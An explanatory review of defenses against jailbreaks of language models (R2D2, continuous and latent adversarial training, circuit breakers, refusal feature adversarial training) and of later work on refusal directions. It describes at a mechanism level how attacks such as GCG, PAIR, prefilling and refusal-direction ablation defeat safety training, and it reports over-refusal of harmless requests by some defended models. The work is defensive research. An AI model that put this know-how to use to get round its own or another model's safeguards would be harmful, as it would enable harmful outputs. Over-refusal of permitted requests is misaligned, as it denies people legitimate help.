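# Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) compared with latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and other jailbreak defenses

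## Three defenses before ReFAT: R2D2, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers (February to July 2024)

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) fine-tunes a language model to refuse harmful requests even when the internal signal that normally triggers refusal is missing. Lei Yu of the University of Toronto developed it during an internship at Meta FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, with Virginie Do, Karen Hambardzumyan and Nicola Cancedda. Their 2024 paper, *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, presents it as a form of adversarial training that needs much less compute than those already in use. The main competing defenses are R2D2, latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breakers, which other groups published between February and July 2024.

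### Jailbreaks, activations and adversarial training

Developers train chat models to turn down requests for help with fraud, weapons and the like. A jailbreak is a prompt, or some other manipulation, that gets the harmful answer anyway. Four attacks turn up again and again in tests of defenses:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a compliant answer likely when it follows the request.
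- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target model complies.
- AutoDAN breeds jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates that people wrote by hand and used against real systems.

A fifth attack, prefilling, requires no search. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, phrased as agreement, and the model continues from there.

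The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) defines it as the percentage of an attack's test prompts that elicit the harmful behavior, as judged by a classifier. A clear attempt by the model counts as a success even if, for example, the malicious code it writes doesn't run. The benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only. *HarmBench* found at least nine incompatible evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and showed that changing only the number of tokens a model generates before scoring could shift the ASR by up to 30%.

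Two of the three defenses work on the inside of the model. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. With $v_l$ for a token's vector after layer $l$, the update that Yu and colleagues describe is

$$v_l = v_{l-1} + \text{attn}_l + \text{ffn}_l$$

where $\text{attn}_l$ is the output of the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and $\text{ffn}_l$ the output of its feed-forward network. This running vector is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. Since later layers build on whatever they receive, a small change to the residual stream partway through can turn a refusal into a compliant answer without touching a word of the prompt.

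Adversarial training means training a model on inputs or activations altered to make it fail, so that it learns to behave correctly anyway. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard form, which comes from work on image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

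The inner problem is to find the alteration $\delta$, within a permitted set $T(x)$, that most increases the model's loss on the right answer $y$. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two because changing the weights also changes which alteration increases the loss most.

The inner search is easy for images because pixel values are continuous and gradients show which way to change them. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens that can't be changed by small amounts, so the search has to try combinations from an exponentially large set. R2D2 runs this search on text, which takes a lot of compute. LAT searches over activations instead, where gradients work directly, and circuit breakers don't use a search.

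### R2D2

An earlier attempt at adversarial training for language models used a fixed set of harmful prompts and failed. Mazeika and colleagues instead built Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) around prompts that keep changing as the model changes. Time was an obstacle because GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center GPU, to produce one attack prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters.

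R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them throughout training. At each step, it draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on them against the model's current weights, computes the losses and updates the weights. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts from becoming too similar.

Every prompt $x_i$ in the pool comes with a target string $t_i$, the harmful text that GCG is trying to elicit. Two losses work on this pair:

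$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

The "away" loss lowers the probability of the harmful target, and the "toward" loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal sentence. A third loss, on harmless conversations, keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

The pool greatly reduces the compute R2D2 needs. Generating eight GCG prompts from scratch at each of the 500 training steps would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours, while the actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. That is still a lot of compute for fine-tuning a small model. GCG tests hundreds of candidate token swaps before it keeps one, and each candidate needs its own pass through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example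 in R2D2.

The R2D2 model, a fine-tune of Mistral 7B, resisted GCG, the attack used in its training, very well. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on the 13B version. Every attack Mazeika and colleagues tried succeeded less often on the R2D2 model than on Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training. But the reduction was much smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, and the researchers suggested that training might need to include several different kinds of attack. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version.

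The MT-Bench score did not reveal that the R2D2 model refused some harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that HarmBench's behaviors are mostly blunt commands, and wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style. The model would refuse "Tell me a story" but answer when the same request began with "Could you please". Harmful requests also got through when rephrased this way. To some extent, then, the model had learned to refuse commands regardless of their content. Standard knowledge benchmarks had not revealed this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn, whereas they leave it on for safety tests.

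Their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), keeps the toward and away losses but perturbs the input token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. It uses ten gradient steps to find the perturbation for each example. They estimate that CAT takes at least 299 times less compute to train than R2D2. On a 40-behavior test, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against their Zephyr model and 40% of the time against R2D2.

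### Latent adversarial training

If embeddings are open to gradient search, so is every later layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, cut the model in two at a chosen layer: $f_{\theta_1}$ turns the input into activations, and $g_{\theta_2}$ turns those activations into an output. The perturbation goes in at the cut:

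$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Latent adversarial training differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where it applies $\delta$. The bound $\epsilon$ matters because an unlimited perturbation could overwrite the activations with anything and leave the model nothing to learn from.

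Latent adversarial training perturbs activations because deeper layers hold more compressed and abstract information than the raw input. A small change there may trigger a failure that nobody has yet found a prompt for. Some activation states correspond to no possible input, so the training also covers states that real attacks can't reach. Casper and colleagues used the perturbations to stand in for inputs that developers failed to foresee, and said explicitly that they weren't defending against someone who can edit activations.

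This version of LAT is untargeted, meaning the perturbation only has to make the model do badly on the desired answer. The researchers tried it on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat, after planting trojans (hidden triggers that set off bad behavior) in each. LAT usually gave a better trade-off between robustness and normal performance than adversarial training on the inputs. It did clearly worse in one experiment on removing trojans from the chat model, and both methods entrenched a trojan further under some settings. The researchers did not test LAT against jailbreaks, but they proposed a targeted version as a possible defense.

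Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, built that version, with Casper among the senior authors. Their data pairs each harmful request $x_i$ with a refusal $c_i$ and a harmful answer $r_i$. The perturbation now has a destination, because it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(r_i \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(c_i \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i)\big)\Big)$$

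which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The model then trains on the same expression with the two answers swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log P\big(c_i \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(r_i \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i)\big)\Big)$$

These are R2D2's toward and away losses, computed with a perturbed residual stream instead of an attack prompt. For each batch, projected gradient descent first adjusts the perturbation to lower the attack loss, shortening the perturbation whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. Training then updates the weights with the perturbation in place. The jailbreak experiments added perturbations at four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30), each with its own bound, and only at the prompt's token positions.

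The last term is computed on harmless data, without perturbation. For Llama-2, it was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers. For Llama-3, it was a penalty on drift from the original model's next-token probabilities (a KL divergence), which generally preserved the model's abilities better.

The Llama-3-8B results, with StrongReject as the judge model, looked like this. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

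| | Original model | Refusal training only | Refusal training, embedding-space training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, ASR | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling, ASR | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Comparing the table's first and last columns overstates LAT's effect, because the final model combines three techniques. Plain refusal training accounts for about five-sixths of the fall in the success rates of both prefilling and GCG. The other two techniques mattered more against PAIR, which refusal training alone had made more successful. Even there, the table doesn't separate LAT's effect from that of the CAT-style embedding perturbation used with it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding-space training without LAT only on Llama-2-7B-chat, where it cut the success rate of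 prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3% and that of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0%. Their comparison with an untargeted variant on Llama-3 is better evidence for the targeted design. The untargeted variant did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

The reduction in compute is clearer. In the LAT paper's comparison on Llama-2, LAT needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2, and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The count of passes doesn't account for how many can run in parallel, which probably explains most of the difference between the two figures. Even the smaller reduction is large, given that LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the paper's measures.

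The ASR figures depend on the judge. When Sheshadri and colleagues rescored the unmodified Llama-3-8B with HarmBench's classifier, GCG's success rate rose from 19.7% to 59.6%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 54.0%. The ranking of the defenses stayed broadly the same, so it is reasonably safe to compare figures within one table but not between papers.

### Circuit breakers

R2D2 and LAT both supervise what the model outputs under attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) objected in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a model trained this way can still produce harmful text once an attacker gets past the refusal. They instead targeted the activations that accompany harmful text, reasoning that the model must pass through these internal states to produce a harmful answer, whatever trick elicits it.

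Their technique, representation rerouting (RR), uses two data sets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, and the retain set contains harmless conversations along with borderline requests that the model should answer. A frozen copy of the original model supplies reference activations for both. On a harmful example $x_s$ the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, \text{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s)\big)\Big)$$

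where $\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\text{rep}_{\text{cb}}$ are the activations of the original model and of the one in training. The loss falls as the new activations turn away from the old ones, and reaches zero when the two are at right angles. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, stops the training from pushing any further. On a harmless example $x_r$ the retain loss is the distance between the two sets of activations:

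$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\|\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \text{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The total loss is a weighted sum of two terms. The rerouting term has nearly all the weight at the start of training, and the two are weighted equally by the last step.

A model like Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so showing it one tends to produce refusal activations. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues deleted the request from some training examples, keeping only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to Llama-3's retain set so that rerouting wouldn't damage the refusals that already worked. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on a single A100, with the rerouting loss applied at layers 10 and 20.

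Their HarmBench results covered Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the R2D2 model as a baseline. All figures are ASR percentages except the MT-Bench scores in the last row.

| | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| HumanJailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
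| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering of activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did slightly better on GCG, the attack it was trained against, but much worse on prefilling and PAIR. Its MT-Bench score is a less fair comparison because the R2D2 model started from Mistral's base version, not the instruction-tuned one. Of the attacks in the table, steering is the closest to what ReFAT defends against. It shifts the residual stream along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and it broke the original Llama-3 more often than any other attack in the table.

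Over-refusal rose modestly. On 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT users, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama-3's from 2.2% to 6.2%, while the R2D2 model refused 10.6%.

Two of their side experiments qualify the result. When they trained on one category of harm and tested on others, protection depended heavily on how similar the categories were, so the method seems to need broad coverage of harmful content even if it needs no examples of attacks. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier to monitor its activations and stop the answer when it detected harm. Averaged over five conditions on Llama-3, that cut ASR from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attacks weren't designed to evade the classifier, so its result is optimistic, but a good part of the benefit may come simply from checking activations at every token.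 The rerouting results come from single-turn tests by the method's own inventors, and attacks later designed specifically against it succeeded far more often.

R2D2 and LAT train a model to respond to attacks with a refusal, such as an apology. A model with circuit breakers may instead begin a harmful answer and then produce incoherent text. To count its refusals, Zou and colleagues therefore had to measure how incoherent its answers were as well as search them for the usual refusal phrases. ReFAT trains for refusal, as R2D2 and LAT do, but it uses harmful requests from the circuit breaker data and takes its perturbation from the refusal direction instead of searching for one.

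## How ReFAT works and what its authors measured (September 2024 to ICLR 2025)

ReFAT builds on a finding from June 2024. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's residual stream controls refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Yu and colleagues released ReFAT in September 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. They argued that jailbreaks work by suppressing this direction, so a model that can refuse without it should be harder to jailbreak.

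### The refusal direction

Finding the direction takes two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The researchers run the model on both, record the activations near the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other. With $v_l(x)$ for the residual stream at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, the difference in means is

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} v_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} v_l(x)$$

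Scaling $r$ to length 1 gives $\hat r$. The two interventions are then

$$v' = v - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} v \;\;\text{(removal)}, \qquad v' = v + r \;\;\text{(addition)}$$

The number $\hat r^{\top} v$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Removal subtracts the component along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate vectors at many layers and kept the one that worked best for each model. They removed it at every layer and token position but added it at only one layer.

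Yu and colleagues instead compute a separate direction for each layer, always at the last token of the user's turn. For their analysis, they used 500 harmful instructions from a collection called AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from another called Alpaca. Their version of removal, refusal feature ablation (RFA), has an extra term:

$$v_l' = v_l - \hat r_l\,\hat r_l^{\top} v_l + \bar r_l$$

Here $\bar r_l$ is the average component of the harmless prompts along the direction. RFA gives a harmful prompt this average component. Plain removal instead sets the component to zero, but on Llama-3-8B the components of harmless prompts aren't near zero. In early tests, Yu and colleagues found that plain removal noticeably damaged the model's performance, probably because it produced activations unlike any the model normally has.

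### Evidence that jailbreaks suppress the direction

Arditi and colleagues had examined how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction, using one adversarial suffix on one model. Yu and colleagues tested four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks) on the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For the HarmBench requests on which an attack succeeded, they measured how the attack shifted the average activation at each layer, then computed the cosine similarity between this shift and the reversed refusal direction. A value of 1 would mean that the attack moves activations straight toward "harmless", and 0 would mean that the shift is at right angles to the refusal direction.

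All four attacks scored well above a baseline built from random splits of the same prompts, except in the earliest layers. The similarity was higher on Gemma but stayed below about 0.6 on Llama-3 and Mistral. Even at 0.6, the refusal direction accounts for only 36% of the shift's squared length, so the attacks also change much else in those two models.

A second experiment tested cause and effect. The researchers reran the successful jailbreak prompts on each model while resetting the component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. The ASR fell sharply for every attack.

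This result is strong, but it has an alternative explanation. Adding the direction can make a model refuse even a harmless request, so restoring it might also block a jailbreak that worked some other way. Yu and colleagues checked that the models stay usable with the direction restored. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, so the model was not refusing everything. A more direct check would have been to count how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous when the direction is restored.

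### Is RFA close to the worst case?

Adversarial training is meant to use the most damaging perturbation, and R2D2, CAT and LAT all search for it. Yu and colleagues skip the search because they argue that RFA already approximates the worst case. Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence about jailbreaks.

They score safety by comparing the probability of a refusal $y_r$ with that of a compliant answer $y_c$. The paper prints the score as one log-probability divided by the other:

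$$z = \frac{\log p(y_r)}{\log p(y_c)}$$

This can't be what they meant, because the printed score rises as the model becomes less safe. For example, log-probabilities of −10 for refusing and −20 for complying give a score of 0.5, and an attack that swaps them raises the score to 2. The log of the ratio, $\log \frac{p(y_r)}{p(y_c)}$, correctly falls from 10 to −10.

For each request that the model refused, the researchers added 99 random vectors of length 1 to the residual stream, one at a time, and then the refusal direction at the same length. They ranked the 100 results by safety score. Directions taken from the last few layers came out close to the most damaging. (The printed formula for this test also adds the direction where an attack would subtract it. Read literally, the two formulas together would reward a vector that *strengthens* refusal.)

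Random vectors are a weak baseline here. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector has a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, with any given direction. Even the best of 99 will usually reach only about 0.04. Almost any direction with a real influence on refusal would therefore beat this baseline, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that the refusal direction has such an influence. A convincing test would compare RFA with a perturbation of equal length found by gradient search, as in LAT. Even if RFA is not the worst possible perturbation, ReFAT can still work, because a weaker perturbation can also be useful for training.

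### The training procedure

ReFAT fine-tunes the model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations, all from the data set that Zou and colleagues built for circuit breakers. Another 150 examples come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful and harmless examples.
2. On every fourth step, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts through the current model and recompute the refusal direction at each layer. The direction moves as the weights change.
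3. With probability 0.5, remove the direction from the activations of the harmful requests. On Llama-3 and Mistral this applies from layer 8 to layer 32, roughly the last 75% of the model.
4. Train the model to give the refusal to the harmful requests and the helpful answer to the harmless ones, whose activations stay unaltered.

With $R$ for the set of directions, $H(x)$ for the activations and $p$ for the probability of removal, the loss is

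$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\,p \log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x) - R) + (1-p)\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big]$$

ReFAT has no "away" loss, so unlike R2D2, CAT and targeted LAT, it needs no examples of harmful answers. It removes the refusal feature only during training, and the finished model runs normally.

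Without its usual signal, the model has to recognize harmful requests from other information in its activations. Such information seems to exist, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Keeping the signal in half of the cases also preserves the model's ordinary way of refusing. Yu and colleagues tried four values of $p$ and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between requests with and without an attack. Training for more than one pass through the data made the model easier to attack.

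The paper is unclear about an important step, how ReFAT removes the refusal direction. The text describes projecting the direction out, as in RFA, but without adding the harmless average, because the researchers found that adding it slowed training and helped little. The loss and the pseudocode instead subtract the whole difference in means, giving $H(x) - R$. These operations differ, as a two-dimensional example shows.

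Suppose there are only two harmful prompts, A at (7, 3) and B at (5, −1), so their mean is (6, 1). Suppose also that the mean of the harmless prompts is (2, 1). The difference in means is $r = (4, 0)$, so the refusal direction lies along the horizontal axis.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (7, 3) | (5, −1) |
| Projection | (0, 3) | (0, −1) |
| Subtraction of $r$ | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
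| RFA, with the harmless average added | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |

Projection gives A and B the same horizontal value, 0, so they can no longer be distinguished along that axis, but harmless prompts average 2. Subtraction moves the average of the harmful prompts to the harmless average, but A is still further toward "harmful" than B. A model trained with subtraction could keep using this remaining difference, which projection removes. Anyone who reimplements ReFAT from the paper has to choose between projection and subtraction.

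### Results on Llama-3-8B

The test set contained 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. Three judge models scored the answers, and the ASR is the average of their scores. The table gives percentages except for the MT-Bench scores and the last row, which counts forward and backward passes through the model per training example.

| | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
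|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ASR | 10.4 | 4.91 | 4.77 | 7.39 | 3.25 | 7.60 |
| GCG, ASR | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 9.06 | 13.3 |
| PAIR, ASR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| AutoDAN, ASR | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| HumanJailbreaks, ASR | 7.13 | 7.22 | 6.27 | 7.98 | 6.27 | 5.54 |
| RFA, ASR | 53.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 10.4 |
| XSTest requests answered | 97.2 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
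| MT-Bench | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.66 | 6.94 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Forward/backward passes | 0/0 | 1/1 | 2566/6 | 11/11 | 11/11 | 1.5/1 |

Refusal training is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same data as ReFAT and differs only in not removing the refusal direction. Refusal training alone did not lower the success rate of GCG or PAIR, while ReFAT more than halved both, so removing the direction clearly helps.

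LAT did better than ReFAT on GCG, AutoDAN and requests with no attack, while ReFAT did better on PAIR and slightly better on HumanJailbreaks. The average ASR over the four prompt-based attacks is 7.8% for ReFAT, 9.0% for LAT and 9.2% for CAT. Including RFA raises the averages to 8.3%, 16.2% and 14.6%. ReFAT's large lead therefore comes from RFA, the attack it trains against, just as R2D2 looked best on GCG in its own authors' tests.

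RFA requires changing a model's activations while it runs, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do. It matters for models whose weights are public, but anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model or look for a different direction to remove.

Under RFA, the original Llama-3 tends to open in a friendly tone and then give the harmful answer, while the ReFAT version often opens in the same tone but then declines or explains why the request is dangerous.

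### Mistral and Gemma

Llama-3 is a poor test of defenses against some attacks, since AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks rarely worked on the undefended model. Mistral-7B was far more vulnerable without a defense, which leaves more room for the defenses to differ.

| | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ASR | 41.1 | 13.5 | 5.59 | 9.71 | 5.79 |
| GCG, ASR | 63.5 | 57.5 | 22.7 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
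| PAIR, ASR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 21.8 |
| AutoDAN, ASR | 77.4 | 50.1 | 27.4 | 32.4 | 28.5 |
| HumanJailbreaks, ASR | 72.9 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| RFA, ASR | 85.6 | 70.0 | 44.6 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| XSTest requests answered | 92.4 | 88.4 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 |

ReFAT did better here than on Llama-3. It beat CAT on every attack and R2D2 on every attack but AutoDAN, and it refused fewer harmless requests than either. PAIR succeeded about half as often against ReFAT as against the other two. On Gemma-7B, ReFAT again had lower attack success rates than CAT on GCG (11.6% against 14.9%) and PAIR (8.75% against 14.8%), and was about level with it on HumanJailbreaks. R2D2 ran into memory and stability problems on Gemma-7B, so the researchers left it out.

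The ReFAT models also rarely refused ordinary questions. Of 5,700 MMLU questions, the Llama-3 model refused none, the Mistral model two and the Gemma model six.

### Gaps in the comparison

Citing limited resources, Yu and colleagues didn't test LAT on Mistral or Gemma, only through the one Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. That model was trained on different data from ReFAT's, using a recipe that combined LAT with refusal training and embedding perturbations. The full recipe cut GCG's success rate threefold in Yu and colleagues' tests, compared with about 22-fold in Sheshadri and colleagues' own, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed. This table doesn't show how LAT would have done with ReFAT's data.

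The tuning may also have favored ReFAT. The researchers compared several settings for their own method on 40 AdvBench requests. They kept the published defaults for CAT and R2D2, after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse.

Yu and colleagues did not test circuit breakers, although ReFAT uses their training data. They call ReFAT the only effective defense against RFA, but that holds only among the methods they tested. Zou and colleagues had found that circuit breakers greatly reduced the success of a similar attack, activation steering. Yu and colleagues also did not test prefilling, although it was among the most effective attacks on the original Llama-3 in both the LAT and circuit breaker papers.

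Yu and colleagues report that GCG still sometimes jailbroke the ReFAT version of Llama-3 with prompts that pushed it into answering in Italian or slang. They suggest that the refusal direction misses such cases because the harmless Alpaca instructions used to compute it differ so much from them in language, and they recommend more varied prompts. But by their own account, the directions used in training came from the training data, not from Alpaca. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, also found that the refusal direction carries over between languages in tests on 14 of them. A likelier cause may be that the refusal examples themselves lacked varied languages, though neither paper tests this.

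### How much cheaper is ReFAT?

R2D2 takes about 1,030 times as many forward and backward passes as ReFAT (2,572 against 2.5), and CAT and LAT take 8.8 times as many (22 against 2.5). Yu and colleagues report these ratios as 1,700 and 10. The second is close enough, but the first is right only for forward passes, where 2,566 divided by 1.5 is about 1,710.

The R2D2 and CAT counts equal those of Xhonneux and colleagues plus one forward and one backward pass for the training update. The paper's table lists 1.5 forward passes per example for ReFAT. This is consistent with the Llama-3 and Mistral settings, where running 64 extra prompts every four steps, at 32 examples per step, adds half a forward pass per example. Gemma's batches held only eight examples, so by the same arithmetic it would need three forward passes per example.

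Counting passes can overstate ReFAT's efficiency. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimated the arithmetic operations in LAT for text classifiers and attributed about two-thirds of them to an eight-step search. On that estimate, dropping the search would cut the operations to about a third. ReFAT's advantage over R2D2 is far larger on any measure, but it is probably well below 1,000-fold in running time, since LAT's advantage over R2D2 was also much smaller in GPU-hours than in passes.

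## Does refusal depend on a single direction? Critiques and successor methods (2025 and 2026)

ReFAT removes one direction at each layer, so its protection could be narrow if refusal also depends on other directions. Researchers have since found many such directions, but they have also found that removing just one usually still disables refusal in an ordinary chat model. Later methods try to train models to keep refusing when one or several directions are removed.

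### Concept cones and independent directions

A difference in means gives a single vector even if others would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions instead. They kept the model frozen and adjusted a vector until removing it disabled refusal and adding it triggered refusal. They also limited how much removing the vector changed the answers to harmless requests.

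They then extended the search to whole regions of activation space, which they call concept cones. An $N$-dimensional cone consists of every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\; r \neq 0$$

of $N$ vectors $b_i$ at right angles to each other. A two-dimensional cone is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows. The coefficients can't be negative, because subtracting one of the vectors would work against refusal. For a region to count as a concept cone, every direction in it has to control refusal, which the researchers checked by sampling 256 directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in small models, so five isn't a sharp limit.

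A cone doesn't prove that a model has several separate refusal mechanisms. Removing one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute their output from the altered activations. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other further on. They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ have it if, at every layer $l$,

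$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ the activation when $\mu$ has been missing from the start. In other words, removing either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the model.

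The search found several directions that came close to this, though each new one was generally less effective than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together kept raising the ASR, and removing four worked better than removing the ordinary refusal direction. Removing several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence for partly separate mechanisms, although the researchers acknowledge that optimizing all the directions toward the same target answers may limit how distinct they are.

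Prompts can also affect these directions. When Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions, the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attack might therefore get around a defense trained only on the ordinary direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for different reasons to refuse, including crime, hate speech, incomplete requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, the directions for its 11 categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions computed from separate batches of prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more.

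Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced expressions of confusion, while the one for crime produced moral objections. The effects looked similar partly because, in the main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, which left little room for differences. At a lower strength, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction.

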